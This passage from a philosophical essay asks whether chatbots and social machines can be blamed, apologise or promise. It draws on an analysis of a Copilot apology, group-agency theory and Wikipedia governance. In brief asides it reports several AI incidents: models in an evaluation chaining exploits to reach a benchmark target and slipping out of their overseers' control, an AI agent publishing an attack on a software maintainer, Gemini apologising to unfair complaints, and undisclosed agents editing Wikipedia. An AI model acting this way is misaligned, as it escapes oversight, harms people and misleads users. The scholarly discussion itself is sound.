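The argument depends heavily on the second step. If Macnamara tells her children to clean their rooms, and their grandmother overhears and cleans them instead, the rooms are clean but the children have not given the response Macnamara sought. Similarly, if a user blames a chatbot and the company's engineers quietly fix the fault, the chatbot has not given the response the user sought.

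The fourth step matters most for machines, although Macnamara was writing about psychopaths. She points out that people can respond to a message by complying with it, believing it or feeling something. A chatbot can follow an instruction and record a correction, but if blame is meant to elicit guilt, neither is enough. She mentions that a critic might say blame is meant to elicit a lesser response that requires no moral competence, and that this objection had not yet appeared in the literature. It is worth developing for anyone who wants to blame machines without attributing feelings to them.

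T. M. Scanlon objects to the second step because people often blame others privately, as when someone resents a colleague for years and never mentions it. Macnamara replies that a message exists before anyone sends it, just as a "No Trespassing" sign is already a message while it is still in the garage. This explains how unexpressed blame can be a message without paradox, but Scanlon can still ask why a person must be able to respond to a message that nobody will ever deliver.

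Michael McKenna compares responsibility to a conversation with three stages, which Russell (2017), in *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*, describes as a moral contribution (the act), moral address (the blame) and a moral account (the reply, which may offer an excuse or a justification). An apology can also serve as the reply. A chatbot's wrong answer, the user's complaint and the chatbot's apology fit this pattern. But McKenna thinks the stages depend on each other, as speaking a language depends on being able to understand replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he holds that someone too impaired to follow the blame cannot make a moral contribution either. If that applies to the chatbot, its wrong answer was a malfunction rather than a moral wrong.

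A machine may still have done wrong even if blaming it, like shaming it, is pointless. Russell objects to McKenna that blame can be justified even when expressing it wouldn't advance the conversation. Macnamara warns that blame can misfire for many reasons unrelated to whether its target is a responsible agent. The argument from communication has to show that the machine can't give the response a blamer seeks, not just that it usually doesn't.

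### An apology for a lost $130

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots never really apologise, though they often use the words of an apology. In one of its examples, from October 2024, a user told Copilot that an answer it had given a few days earlier was wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that and understood how frustrating it can be to lose money over incorrect information. It asked what the topic had been so that it could give the correct information this time, and said that the user's trust was important to it and that it wanted to help put things right.

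Magnus and colleagues distinguish two extremes of apology. A *rote* apology, such as the recording a bank plays to callers on hold, does little more than music would. A *categorical* apology, a term from the philosopher Nick Smith, is the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features of it, and the Copilot reply does badly when judged against them.

| Feature of a categorical apology | The Copilot reply |
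|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledges the facts | Barely. It repeats that the user lost money, then has to ask what the answer was about. |
| 2. Accepts responsibility | No. A bystander could also be "sorry to hear that". |
| 3. Comes from the party responsible | Doubtful. Microsoft may be the responsible party, and Microsoft isn't speaking. |
| 4. Acknowledges the actual harm, and not just a lesser one | Partly. It mentions the money but dwells on the frustration. |
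| 5. Identifies the moral principle | No. |
| 6. Shares that principle with the victim | No, since it identifies none. |
| 7. Recognises the victim as a moral agent | In manner only, much as a shop values its customers' trust. |
| 8. Conveys unconditional regret | No. It regrets the news, not the answer. |
| 9. Reaches the victim | Yes. |
| 10. Commits to reform and redress | Weakly. It offers a correct answer but no money, and says nothing about future users or questions. |
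| 11. Has the right intentions | Only if Copilot has intentions. |
| 12. Has the right emotions | It has words of sympathy, but there is no good evidence of sorrow or guilt. |

The reply clearly has one feature, and perhaps four others in part. But a tired call-centre employee could have typed the same words, and nobody would conclude that the employee was incapable of apologising. Much of the problem is the reply's wording. Suppose the answer had been about parking, and a better chatbot wrote, "I told you parking was free on Sundays. That was false. I guessed when I should have checked. It is wrong to present a guess as a fact to someone who will rely on it. You paid a $130 fine because of my answer." In words at least, this has the first, second, fourth, fifth and eighth features.

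Better wording can't supply the features of an apology that depend on the speaker. The speaker has to be the party responsible, share the principle it cites, intend what it says and feel something appropriate. A chatbot might meet part of the tenth feature by giving users good grounds to expect fewer errors, and Magnus and colleagues think that future ones may. Copilot can't meet the part that requires redress, because it has no money to pay back the $130.

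Smith treats the twelve features as a benchmark, not as necessary conditions, and many real apologies between people fall short of it. Magnus and colleagues therefore accept that a low score shows only that a chatbot's apology is not categorical. They argue separately that it isn't an apology at all, because chatbots lack both linguistic and moral agency.

### Speaking for oneself

Many philosophers think that to assert something sincerely, a speaker must believe it and intend to communicate it. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots have beliefs or intentions. They acknowledge that others disagree, including Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have somewhat belief-like states. So Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot could not apologise even if it could assert things.

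The philosopher J. L. Austin called apologising a performative, an utterance that does something when the right person makes it in the right circumstances. When an umpire calls a player out, the player is out. A spectator who shouts the same word is only expressing an opinion, even if the spectator saw the play more clearly. Likewise, an apology needs a speaker with the standing to make it.

The other reason is that an apology has to be in the first person. If you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that *they* are angry, not that you are. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot produces "I" only because its training text contains so much first-person language, and that echoing such language doesn't give it beliefs about itself.

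This last claim can be tested, and some evidence now points against it. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews experiments on what language models can report about themselves. Models trained into a particular habit could describe it when asked. In a study by Jack Lindsey, researchers planted the internal representation of a concept in a model and measured the effect on what it reported about its own state. The model showed some awareness of its state, but very unreliably. Such results are hard to explain as echoes of human writing, because nothing people wrote could tell a model which habit it had just acquired. They still fall well short of showing remorse, since a person can know that they have a habit of interrupting and not be sorry about it.

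According to the argument from moral agency, to accept an apology a person has to regard the speaker as accountable and able to make a credible commitment to do better. Magnus and colleagues say that chatbots can't make plans or keep up long-term relationships, partly because many of them forget a conversation once the user closes it. Magnus and colleagues noted that some developers had already given their systems memory, and this reason weakens as more do so. But they also argue that if a chatbot does better after apologising, this doesn't show that its apology expressed a decision to change.

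The objection that a machine's apology is only words is a good one, and part of it can be tested. Suppose a system with memory apologises for guessing, and researchers then give it 50 similar questions twice, once with the apology in its memory and once with it deleted. If the system guesses 20 times without the apology and 5 times with it, the apology affected its later conduct, whereas 20 guesses in both cases would mean it had no effect. A drop in guessing would not prove a change of heart, since a note reading "check the facts first" might work just as well, but it would show that the apology was more than words.

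Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever someone complains, whether or not the complaint is fair. When a user asked Google's Gemini why it had made the surgeon in its story a man, it apologised for "a subconscious bias". A person who apologised to everyone like this might be showing deference or trying to keep the peace, but we would stop taking the apologies seriously. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology is worth still less, because the chatbot doesn't even want to keep the peace.

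These requirements still allow a person to apologise to something that isn't a moral agent. Smith imagines apologising to his dog for neglecting it, and thinks this could mean a good deal to him. A person might likewise apologise to a chatbot and mean it, as the participant who felt bad about ignoring an AI group member might have done. Magnus and colleagues accept this, but deny that a dog or a chatbot can apologise to us.

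### Why pretending helps with facts but not with apologies

Even if chatbots don't literally assert anything, it might still be sensible to treat their output as if they did. The philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks that people who talk to chatbots are playing a kind of make-believe and aren't deluded. Magnus and colleagues accept this account for assertions and ask whether it could also work for apologies.

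Mallory's account relies on Kendall Walton's distinction between two kinds of make-believe. When a child pretends that a sofa is a fire engine, the pretence itself matters, and a chair would do just as well. When a friend helps you find a star by telling you to look up from Orion's belt, you both speak as if there were a hunter in the sky, but you use the pretence to point at real stars.

If a chatbot writes that a museum closes at five, the user can treat this as an assertion by pretending that someone has said it, and then check the museum's website or arrive by four. The pretence leads to a fact about the museum. If the chatbot writes that it is sorry, the user can pretend that it has feelings and intentions, but this leads only to more pretence about the chatbot.

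Magnus and colleagues allow one exception. If a future chatbot apologised more profusely for worse mistakes, and refused to apologise when it had made none, its apologies would give the user useful information. This seems right, but they would still be error reports in polite language rather than real apologies. A coloured light that went from green to red would carry the same information.

If a chatbot writes that it will check the price before booking, a user who treats this as a promise may learn what the system is likely to do, which is useful in the same way as a weather forecast. But a promise also gives its recipient a claim on the speaker. If a friend promises to water your plants and forgets, you can demand an explanation, and beforehand only you could have released the friend from the promise. A chatbot may predict its own behaviour very accurately without giving the user any such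 claim.

### Communication without a mind at the other end

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account of communication explains how people can communicate so easily with chatbots, even if chatbots can't assert, promise or apologise. As Fenoglio presents it, communication consists of three selections, rather than the transfer of a meaning from one mind to another. The first is what to communicate, out of everything that could be communicated (the *information*). The second is what form to give it (the *utterance*). In the third, the receiver distinguishes what the message is about from the act of communicating it, and interprets it (the *understanding*). Communication is complete once the third selection has happened, whether or not the receiver understood what the sender had in mind.

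Elena Esposito applied this to algorithms. Since nobody can inspect the sender's mind anyway, an algorithm can take part in communication without understanding anything, as long as people interpret its output and respond to it. The output must be somewhat unpredictable, because people don't interpret a reply they already know in full, but they also can't make sense of random noise. Copilot's reply easily meets these conditions. The user can read it as an offer of help, decide it is worth accepting, and type in the topic of the earlier question.

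But the account works just as well if everything in the reply is false. It explains how the user came to understand an offer, but it doesn't establish whether the offer was sincere, whether the earlier answer was justified, or who now owes the user $130. Fenoglio makes a similar criticism. Luhmann deliberately set aside questions of correctness and obligation, and Esposito followed him.

To fill the gap, Fenoglio turns to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. To assert something is to take on a *commitment*. If you tell a visitor that the pharmacy closes at six, you are also committed to its being shut at seven, and you have to defend or withdraw the claim if someone objects. You have an *entitlement* to the claim if you can back it up, for example by having just read the sign on the door. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments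 and entitlements, and they stop taking your word if you are wrong too often.

On this basis, Fenoglio calls the exchange between a person and a language model *asymmetric communication*, and gives it three conditions:

- only the receiver enforces standards of correctness;
- only human beings bear commitments and accountability;
- what an output counts for depends entirely on whether and how people take it up.

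In the Copilot case, the user was the one who discovered that the answer was wrong and lost the money. If nobody had read the answer, it would not have mattered. Fenoglio holds that an answer like this can be wrong without being the model's mistake, because the model never committed itself to anything. More powerful models make the three conditions easier to forget but don't change them.

He applies the same reasoning to an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face reported in July 2026, in which models under evaluation chained unforeseen exploits to reach a benchmark target. The people who were supposed to control the models lost control of them, but people had set the target, the permissions and the boundary, and people had to answer for the breach. He is right that losing control of a system does not relieve anyone of responsibility for it, though this leaves open whether the system could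 also be answerable.

### Whether behaviour could settle the matter

Fenoglio calls his criterion "not behavioral but positional". To make a commitment, a speaker must have a place in a practice where people assess one another. Others must be able to challenge its actions and impose sanctions, and the speaker must bear the consequences if they withdraw its entitlements. He concludes that no behaviour could show that a machine had such a place, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

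This is partly right. The spectator with good eyesight does not become an umpire by getting every decision right, because somebody has to make the appointment. But leagues appoint people who have shown that they can judge a game, and parents start to rely on a child's promises as the child starts to keep them. Fenoglio's argument shows only that behaviour can't amount to standing. Behaviour can still be an excellent reason to grant standing, so a machine's record could matter a great deal to an institution deciding whether to accept its word.

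His criterion also has trouble with existing cases. Wikipedia's editors can question a bot's edits and withdraw the approval it needs to run, which puts the bot in much of the position he describes. He could reply that the bot's operator bears the consequences. But suppose the operator has lost interest, and the bot has run unattended for years before the editors block it. Either the bot bears the consequences, because it can no longer edit, or nobody does, because nothing matters to the bot. The second answer is more plausible, but it depends on what the bot is like, and Fenoglio wanted to settle the question without asking that. He could instead reply that the bot doesn't assess the editors in return. Yet a bot that reverts vandalism does assess their work in a sense, and to deny that this counts, he would again have to consider what the bot is like, not only its position.

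A hypothetical law makes his open question easier to judge. It would require every AI agent that gives financial advice to have a registered identity, a public record of its undertakings and a deposit of $5,000. A user who lost $130 through a broken undertaking could collect it from the deposit, and an agent whose deposit fell below $1,000 would lose its licence. People could then challenge the agent, penalise it and withdraw its entitlement to advise, and its undertakings, unlike forecasts, would give users a claim.

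This would make the agent's promises more credible, but it is doubtful that the agent would be the one making them. The deposit would be the company's money, and the company could register a new agent the day after the old one lost its licence. To prevent that, the law would have to pursue the company. Institutions could probably create something that works like a machine's promise, but as long as a company can discard the machine and start again, a person or company will have to be answerable for it.

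### Holding machines responsible in a weaker sense

Many writers fear a "responsibility gap", in which an autonomous system does harm and nobody seems to be a fair target for blame. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) approaches this problem from the perspective of those who blame. Drawing on Watson and David Shoemaker, he argues that people can hold AI systems responsible in some of the senses that philosophers distinguish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker separates three kinds of responsibility. Attributability concerns what an action reveals about someone's character, answerability concerns their judgement, and accountability concerns their regard for others.

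These senses do not fit the Copilot case equally well. If Copilot often states guesses as facts, the user can reasonably treat the wrong answer as typical of it, which is at least similar to attributing an answer to someone's character. The user can also ask Copilot why it gave that answer, and may get a useful reply. It is much harder to say that the answer showed a lack of regard for the user.

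Tigard also considers sanctions, and expects them to work less well on a system more intelligent than people. He notes that we fine corporations even though they are unlikely to respond as a guilty person would. This comes close to the objection Macnamara found missing from the literature, since it requires something less than guilt from the target. But a sanction that changes how an AI system behaves is a form of training, and training belongs to what Strawson called the objective attitude. We can train a system this way without addressing it as someone who did wrong. Tigard admits that his mechanisms depart from the robust responsibility we ascribe to one another, and that accounts based on consequences will not satisfy everyone. His proposal is a sensible way to manage machines, but it doesn't show that they can take part in the exchange McKenna describes.

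Banks and de Graaf go further in treating people and machines alike. The standard transmission model of communication has a source, a message, a channel and a receiver. Their "agent-agnostic" model assigns these roles by function, so a machine can be more than the channel. They suggest three criteria that a person or a machine might meet: agency (the capacity to make a difference through action), interactivity (each message depends on the one before) and influence on the other party. When an internet-connected toothbrush beeps to remind its owner to brush, one can describe the software as the source, the toothbrush as the channel and the owner as the receiver.

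The model is useful for researchers who would otherwise overlook what the toothbrush contributes. But Banks and de Graaf acknowledge that its bar for agency is low enough to include a speed bump. The toothbrush can remind its owner, but it makes no sense to demand that it apologise for forgetting. The model identifies what can be a sender, but apology depends on what the sender can be held to afterwards.

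In *What makes a robot 'social'?*, Jones (2017) sets a much stricter standard, under which a robot would be an authentic social agent only if it could take a personal stance and others recognised it as taking one. She warns that talk about robots tends to overlook this requirement. People who say they trust a machine may at first mean that it works reliably, but end up talking about it as they would about someone who could trust them back. Copilot's remark that the user's trust is important to it encourages this shift.

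Kropf, in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, argues that robots that look after patients could be answerable without being accountable. He divides answerability into a subjective side, the actor's reasons and justifications, and an objective side, whether the explanation is comprehensible and morally good. He thinks patients may be entitled to demand explanations from a care robot, although current robots can be sincere only in a minimal sense.

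A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a machine that has to explain why it did something can at best supply a history of causes, which would mean it has no reasons to give. That objection is fair if a robot refuses to bring a patient another painkiller and reports only which of its internal values crossed a threshold. But the robot might instead reply that the last dose was two hours ago and the doctor's limit is one every four hours. That has the form of a reason, and the patient can dispute it. If the patient says that the nurse recorded the wrong time, and the robot checks the chart, finds the error and brings the pill, then it has given its grounds and revised its decision when they turned out to be wrong, which is most of what answerability requires. As with the refund agent, it remains uncertain whether the stated reason was behind the action.

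### What a machine may do on each view

On all these views, a machine can *inform* people. Banks and de Graaf treat the machine simply as a source. Magnus and colleagues treat its statements as make-believe assertions, and Fenoglio treats them as candidates that people accept or reject.

*Explaining* is more contested. Kropf would let a patient demand an explanation from the robot itself. Fenoglio would treat the explanation as more output for people to assess, even if it accurately described how the system worked. This may make little difference to the patient who wants the painkiller, as long as the explanation is true and someone can act on it. On every view, a machine can also *correct itself*, in that it can replace a wrong answer with a right one and make the same error less often, but Fenoglio denies that this amounts to owning up to a mistake.

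A machine can predict its own conduct, but it makes a promise only if it gives someone a claim against it. On Fenoglio's view, it cannot do that unless institutions change, and Tigard's sanctions could at most make its predictions more reliable. For now, a user who wants a promise should get it from the company.

Apology is the hardest case. Magnus and colleagues hold that a chatbot can make only rote apologies. On Tigard and Kropf's account, people can demand more of machines, but neither a sanction nor an explanation expresses remorse. The same doubt applies to the apology that MJ Rathbun, an AI agent, made after publishing an attack on a software maintainer. The argument that a machine can't apologise is strongest if an apology requires guilt. If it requires only an accurate admission and a lasting change in conduct, a machine might eventually be able to apologise, and the main obstacle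 would be that it can't make amends on its own behalf. In the Copilot case, the chatbot could have said plainly that the earlier answer was wrong and told the user how to complain to Microsoft, which can apologise and pay the $130.

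## Whether people and computers together can be a moral agent

Microsoft, unlike Copilot, could pay back the $130. Microsoft isn't a human being either, but people blame companies, sue them and accept apologies from them. If a company can be responsible for what it does, a social machine in the collective sense might be too. Wikipedia, for example, could then be to blame for something even when none of its editors is.

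### When a group is an agent

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the company operating it was extremely careless about safety. But the courts held no individual responsible in proportion to the harm, and they did not treat the company itself as something that could be responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that a company can be to blame in its own right, over and above the people in it.

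He does not infer this from the lack of anyone else to blame, because sometimes nobody is to blame. If pedestrians in a town centre converge in a way no one could have foreseen, and the crush injures some of them, perhaps nobody did wrong. The pedestrians are too loose a collection to have done wrong together.

List takes his conditions for group agency from earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. A group is an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. This is a low bar, which even a thermostat arguably clears. Before others can hold a group responsible, it must also

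- be able to judge its own choices right or wrong, and let those judgements guide it;
- have the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it;
- have control over which option it takes.

A ferry company could meet the first of these conditions by setting up a safety board with the power to stop a sailing. But the philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that all talk of what a group believes or wants is a metaphor for what its members believe or want. If he was right, the board's judgement is only the judgement of its members.

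### How a group can decide what its members reject

Voting shows why this is too simple. Suppose three Wikipedia editors are deciding whether to block a bot, and they vote on two premises and a conclusion.

| | The bot ran without approval | If it ran without approval, we should block it | We should block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
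| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each editor is consistent. Ben thinks the bot had no approval but doesn't accept the rule, while Chloe accepts the rule but thinks the bot had approval. Yet a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. *Paradoxes*, an introduction to the theory of how groups combine judgements, describes the same pattern in a panel of experts on carbon emissions and global warming.

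The editors can avoid contradicting themselves by voting only on the premises and drawing the conclusion from them. They will then block the bot, although two of the three think they shouldn't. With one more premise, a group can reach a verdict that every member rejects. List describes a court that must find a defendant liable if the defendant did a certain act, a contract prohibited the act, and the contract was valid. Each of the three judges rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. All three therefore think the defendant isn't liable, but each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a court that reasons from its premises must find the defendant liable.

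"The court thinks the defendant is liable" can't be shorthand for what the judges think, because no judge thinks the defendant is liable. If they voted directly on liability instead, the verdict would contradict their majority answers to the questions it depends on. In general, a group that wants consistent judgements on connected questions cannot always follow the majority on every one.

The court example shows that a group can have a judgement of its own. It is weaker evidence that a group can have responsibility of its own. The judges chose, or at least kept, their procedure and could see where it was leading, so a defendant who lost unfairly could blame them. List accepts that individuals may be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, authorising them or designing its procedures. He only denies that their shares must add up to all of the group's responsibility, and the ferry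 disaster is better evidence for that than the court example.

### Groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that organised groups are already a kind of AI, with people in place of electronic hardware. A company takes in information, combines it according to rules and acts on the result. If a company can be responsible despite not being human, then not being human doesn't rule a machine out either. To qualify, an AI system would have to be "conversable", Pettit's word for something that can reply with reasons when people challenge it with reasons. List doesn't claim that the AI systems of 2021 qualified.

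List discusses an important difference between companies and AI systems. People make up a company, but they only design and start an AI system, much as parents bring up a child who then acts independently. A company may be able to respond to reasons only because the people in it can. List replies that it doesn't matter how a group manages to respond, as long as it does. But when someone tells a safety board about a drowned passenger, the people on the board understand what that means. Véliz and Semler disagreed about whether a machine could understand it without them, and the comparison with companies doesn't help to answer that question.

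The comparison is more useful for groups that contain both people and machines. List points out that if an artificial agent took over the work of your cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, you would still be the one acting. In the same way, a group could be responsible for a decision that a program helped to carry out, whether or not the program was an agent. Philosophers have only begun to discuss such mixed groups. The programme for *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), a workshop of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy.

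### Blaming a system that may not deserve it

List's proposals for holding AI systems responsible cover fines and compensation but, as Altehenger and Menges (2024) point out in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, not blame. They ask what blame does for people, and which of these things it can still do when its target is an AI system. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety.

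Blame can't make the car suffer, though Altehenger and Menges doubt that making wrongdoers suffer has any value in itself. Blame might change the car's behaviour if engineers build cars that learn from complaints. The car can't discuss its priorities, but pedestrians can discuss them with each other, as people today discuss the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders. Pedestrians can protest to stand up for their safety and show bystanders what they care about. People can also stop relying on the car, as donors might give less to Greenpeace after one of its activists injured two spectators while parachuting into a football stadium.

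Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They don't claim that any AI system deserves blame. Blaming someone who doesn't deserve it is normally unfair, but they think this matters much less if the blame can't hurt its target.

On Macnamara's view, blame seeks a response from the wrongdoer. Most of the benefits Altehenger and Menges describe come instead from the people who complain or overhear the complaint. Pedestrians could therefore get nearly all of them by blaming the manufacturer, which can also change the car. Altehenger and Menges admit that blaming the car may let the real culprit escape blame. They reply that there may be no culprit, or that the culprit may be absent when the victim needs support. But a bystander can support a shaken pedestrian without blaming the car, so the case for blaming it seems fairly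 weak.

The case for blaming a group with human members is stronger. If someone blames Wikipedia for a false article about them, editors can read the complaint, feel bad and correct the article.

### Wikipedia and an online manhunt

"Wikipedia" can mean the Wikimedia Foundation, which has a board and staff and meets List's conditions about as well as other organisations do. It can also mean the volunteer editors together with their software and bots, and it is harder to say whether that combination meets the conditions.

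The editors have set out what they are trying to produce in written policies. They settle most disputes by discussion, and on the English-language Wikipedia an elected Arbitration Committee rules on serious disputes about conduct. The committee votes separately on principles, findings of fact and remedies, so its decisions could be inconsistent in the same way as those of the three editors in the example. The community can therefore judge what it does and act on its judgement, and people who object to an article can tell the community. Its control is less reliable, because almost anyone can add a false sentence before an editor can stop them.

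It makes sense, then, to hold the Wikipedia community responsible for the decisions it makes through its procedures, such as banning the AI agent in 2026. If someone adds a lie to an article and an editor removes it two minutes later, only the person who wrote it is responsible for it. If the subject of the article complains, and the editors discuss the complaint and decide to keep the sentence, the community is responsible too.

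The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen drew a similar line in *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2009), which is about whose word a reader takes when believing an article. According to The Signpost (2009), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, she argued that a mature article reflecting a consensus may be the testimony of the group, while other articles are the testimony of their main authors. Tollefsen called Wikipedia "an immature epistemic agent" and compared its claims to a child's. Her comparison is about knowledge, but it also suits responsibility, since adults hold children responsible for more as they become able to manage more.

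Other online groups have no such procedures. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, people on several websites tried to identify the bombers from photographs, and accused people who had nothing to do with the attack. O'Hara writes in *Social Machines as an Approach to Group Privacy* that these efforts "bordered on farce". The crowd shared an aim, as workers on strike do, but List argues that acting together towards a common aim is not enough to make a group an agent. Nobody could decide on the crowd's behalf that the evidence against someone was too weak, or withdraw an accusation once it had spread.

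The people who made false accusations were responsible for them, and the companies that ran the websites may have been responsible for leaving them up. There was no further agent to blame. A network's size and speed have little to do with whether it is an agent. O'Hara recounts a 2009 contest to find ten weather balloons hidden around the United States, in which a team of four at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited over 5,000 people in less than ten hours by paying them both to search and to recruit others. If that network had caused harm, the team that designed the payments would have been an obvious candidate for responsibility.

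### When nobody seems to be responsible

In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave what became the standard argument that learning machines create a responsibility gap. To be responsible for something, a person needs some control over it and some knowledge of what will happen. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't fully predict or control what it will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible. The machine isn't responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent, so nobody is responsible for what it does.

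Suppose that a Wikipedia bot learns to recognise vandalism, and one night it deletes 300 accurate edits because their authors write in an unfamiliar dialect. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, sort the replies to Matthias into three kinds, which would treat the bot's mistake as follows:

- Someone is responsible after all. The operator could have made the bot flag edits for people to check.
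- Nobody is responsible, because this was an accident.
- We should change our conditions for responsibility so that the operator can be responsible without having had full control.

The first reply covers more cases than Matthias allows. An operator who can't predict which edits a bot will wrongly delete can still predict that it will wrongly delete some. List thinks responsibility gaps are possible, but he also denies that unpredictability alone is an excuse. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that AI has created a new problem, arguing that our practices of blame were already badly flawed and that the people behind AI systems, and their aims for those systems, matter more than how opaque the systems are.

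Harm can also come from many small acts, none of them wrong. Suppose one person posts a photograph of a man with a rucksack near the finish line, another asks whether anyone knows him, a third posts a name, and a program shows the thread to more people because it is popular. By morning, strangers are threatening the man's family. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, calls such results *distributed moral actions*. He proposes that, by default, every person or program that helped cause the result should bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended, though this default can be overridden in a particular case.

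Floridi's proposal gives everyone in the network a reason to be careful. But it treats the person who asked an innocent question like the person who posted the name, at least until someone argues for an exception. It is also unclear what holding the program that ranked the thread fully responsible would involve, beyond changing its settings. The proposal is reasonable as a rule about who must help repair the damage, but it works less well as an account of who deserves blame.

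### Assigning duties in advance

A more practical response is to decide who will be responsible before anything goes wrong. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be responsible or its legal representatives take on the responsibility. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if they did nothing wrong.

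*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI asks too much, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there is already a good case for holding the group responsible. A contract can settle who pays for a harm, which is different from who is to blame for it.

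The vandalism bot's operator might have agreed beforehand to read complaints every day, stop the bot if it went wrong and restore anything it had wrongly deleted. Ignoring complaints for a week would then be ordinary negligence, with no gap in responsibility. If the operator does everything promised and the bot still deletes 300 good edits overnight, the operator has to restore them but has done nothing blameworthy. It seems better to call this an accident that somebody has a duty to put right, though some people will feel that there is still a gap.

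Such duties help only if people accept them. In 2026, undisclosed AI agents tried to edit Wikipedia, although the site requires operators to disclose their bots. A rule that makes the operator responsible does little for editors who can't identify the operator.

### Carrying blame and apology between people

A social machine can also matter morally without being a moral agent, because people use it to blame, excuse and forgive each other. For example, if one Wikipedia editor deletes a week of another's work by mistake, the second may complain on the article's discussion page, and the first may check what happened, apologise and restore the text. Both editors are moral agents, and their exchange is real whether or not Wikipedia as a whole is a moral agent.

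Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016), in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*, describe a small pilot study that shows why this role matters. Patients with long-term conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis were willing to let an app record their movements and report to their clinic. They worried more that the staff might stop giving them personal care than about being recorded. They wanted the app to support their relationship with the clinic, not replace it.

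In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2013) uses "infraethics" for things that are morally neutral in themselves but make good or bad conduct easier. A social machine needs at least three such things to support blame and apology: lasting identities, a record of who did what, and a way to appeal.

The editor who lost a week's work has to be able to address the account that deleted it, and the apology has to come from that account. A legal name isn't necessary, because someone who has used a pseudonym for years also has a reputation to protect. O'Hara quotes Adam Smith's remark that a poor man in a village has "a character to lose", whereas in a great city nobody notices how he behaves. Similarly, people who use a new account for every comment have no reputation to lose. A bot's account also has to be traceable to its operator, since the bot can't make amends.

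Wikipedia's page histories show which account made each change, and when. Without them, the injured editor might blame the wrong person, who couldn't prove their innocence. But a history doesn't show why a bot made a change. List discusses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a machine's internal states as a flight recorder does for an aircraft.

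People also need a way to explain or justify their actions to someone who can respond. An editor blocked for vandalism may have been correcting an error, but explaining this helps only if someone who hears the explanation can lift the block. Engen and colleagues note that moderators usually have more power to act than other members of an online community, so the ability to appeal their actions is especially important. Ideally, a different moderator would hear the appeal.

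The message board 4chan, where part of the Boston manhunt took place, did badly on all of these. Most of its users post anonymously, old discussions disappear, and anyone the crowd wrongly accused had no one to appeal to. If an accuser had felt guilty and posted an apology, the accused person couldn't have known whether it came from a real accuser.

Lasting identities and records also have drawbacks. Some witnesses who reported violence to Ushahidi in Kenya would have been in danger if their names had appeared on the map. A site like that may have to let its contributors stay anonymous, and its administrators then have to check the reports and answer for the ones they publish.

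## How people judge the moral agency of machines

When a bot deletes someone's work, that person usually decides who is to blame without any philosophical analysis. Psychologists and communication researchers have collected many such judgements, mostly by describing a machine to people and asking them to rate it. The ratings measure perceived moral agency, so they can't establish whether the machine is a moral agent, except perhaps on the relational view. They still matter in practice, because people who blame the bot may not hold its operator responsible.

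### Two dimensions of mind

Much of this research goes back to a survey that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007. They showed people pictures and brief descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked how capable each was of things such as feeling afraid. Entities that scored high for self-control tended to score high for memory, and those that scored high for fear also tended to score high for pain and pleasure. Gray and colleagues concluded that people place minds on two dimensions. One, *agency*, is about being able to make plans and carry them out. The other, *experience*, is about being able to have sensations and emotions. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, the robot scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, but about as low as a dead person for experience.

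The two dimensions seem to line up with the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. Gray and Wegner argued that we hold something responsible mainly because we think it can plan and act, and think it can be wronged mainly because we think it can feel. But the link between agency and responsibility is partly built into the measure. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) lists morality itself among the capacities that make up agency. Someone who thinks a robot can tell right from wrong will therefore give it a higher score for agency, and will very likely also consider it more responsible.

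### A questionnaire about moral agency

Banks's perceived moral agency scale (2019) has ten statements in two groups. Banks narrowed these down from a larger set using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding statements that people tend to rate alike. Six are about *morality*, including both moral reasoning and moral intuition. The other four are about *dependency*, meaning reliance on programming or other human control. A made-up example of a dependency statement is "The robot can do only what its programmers told it to do."

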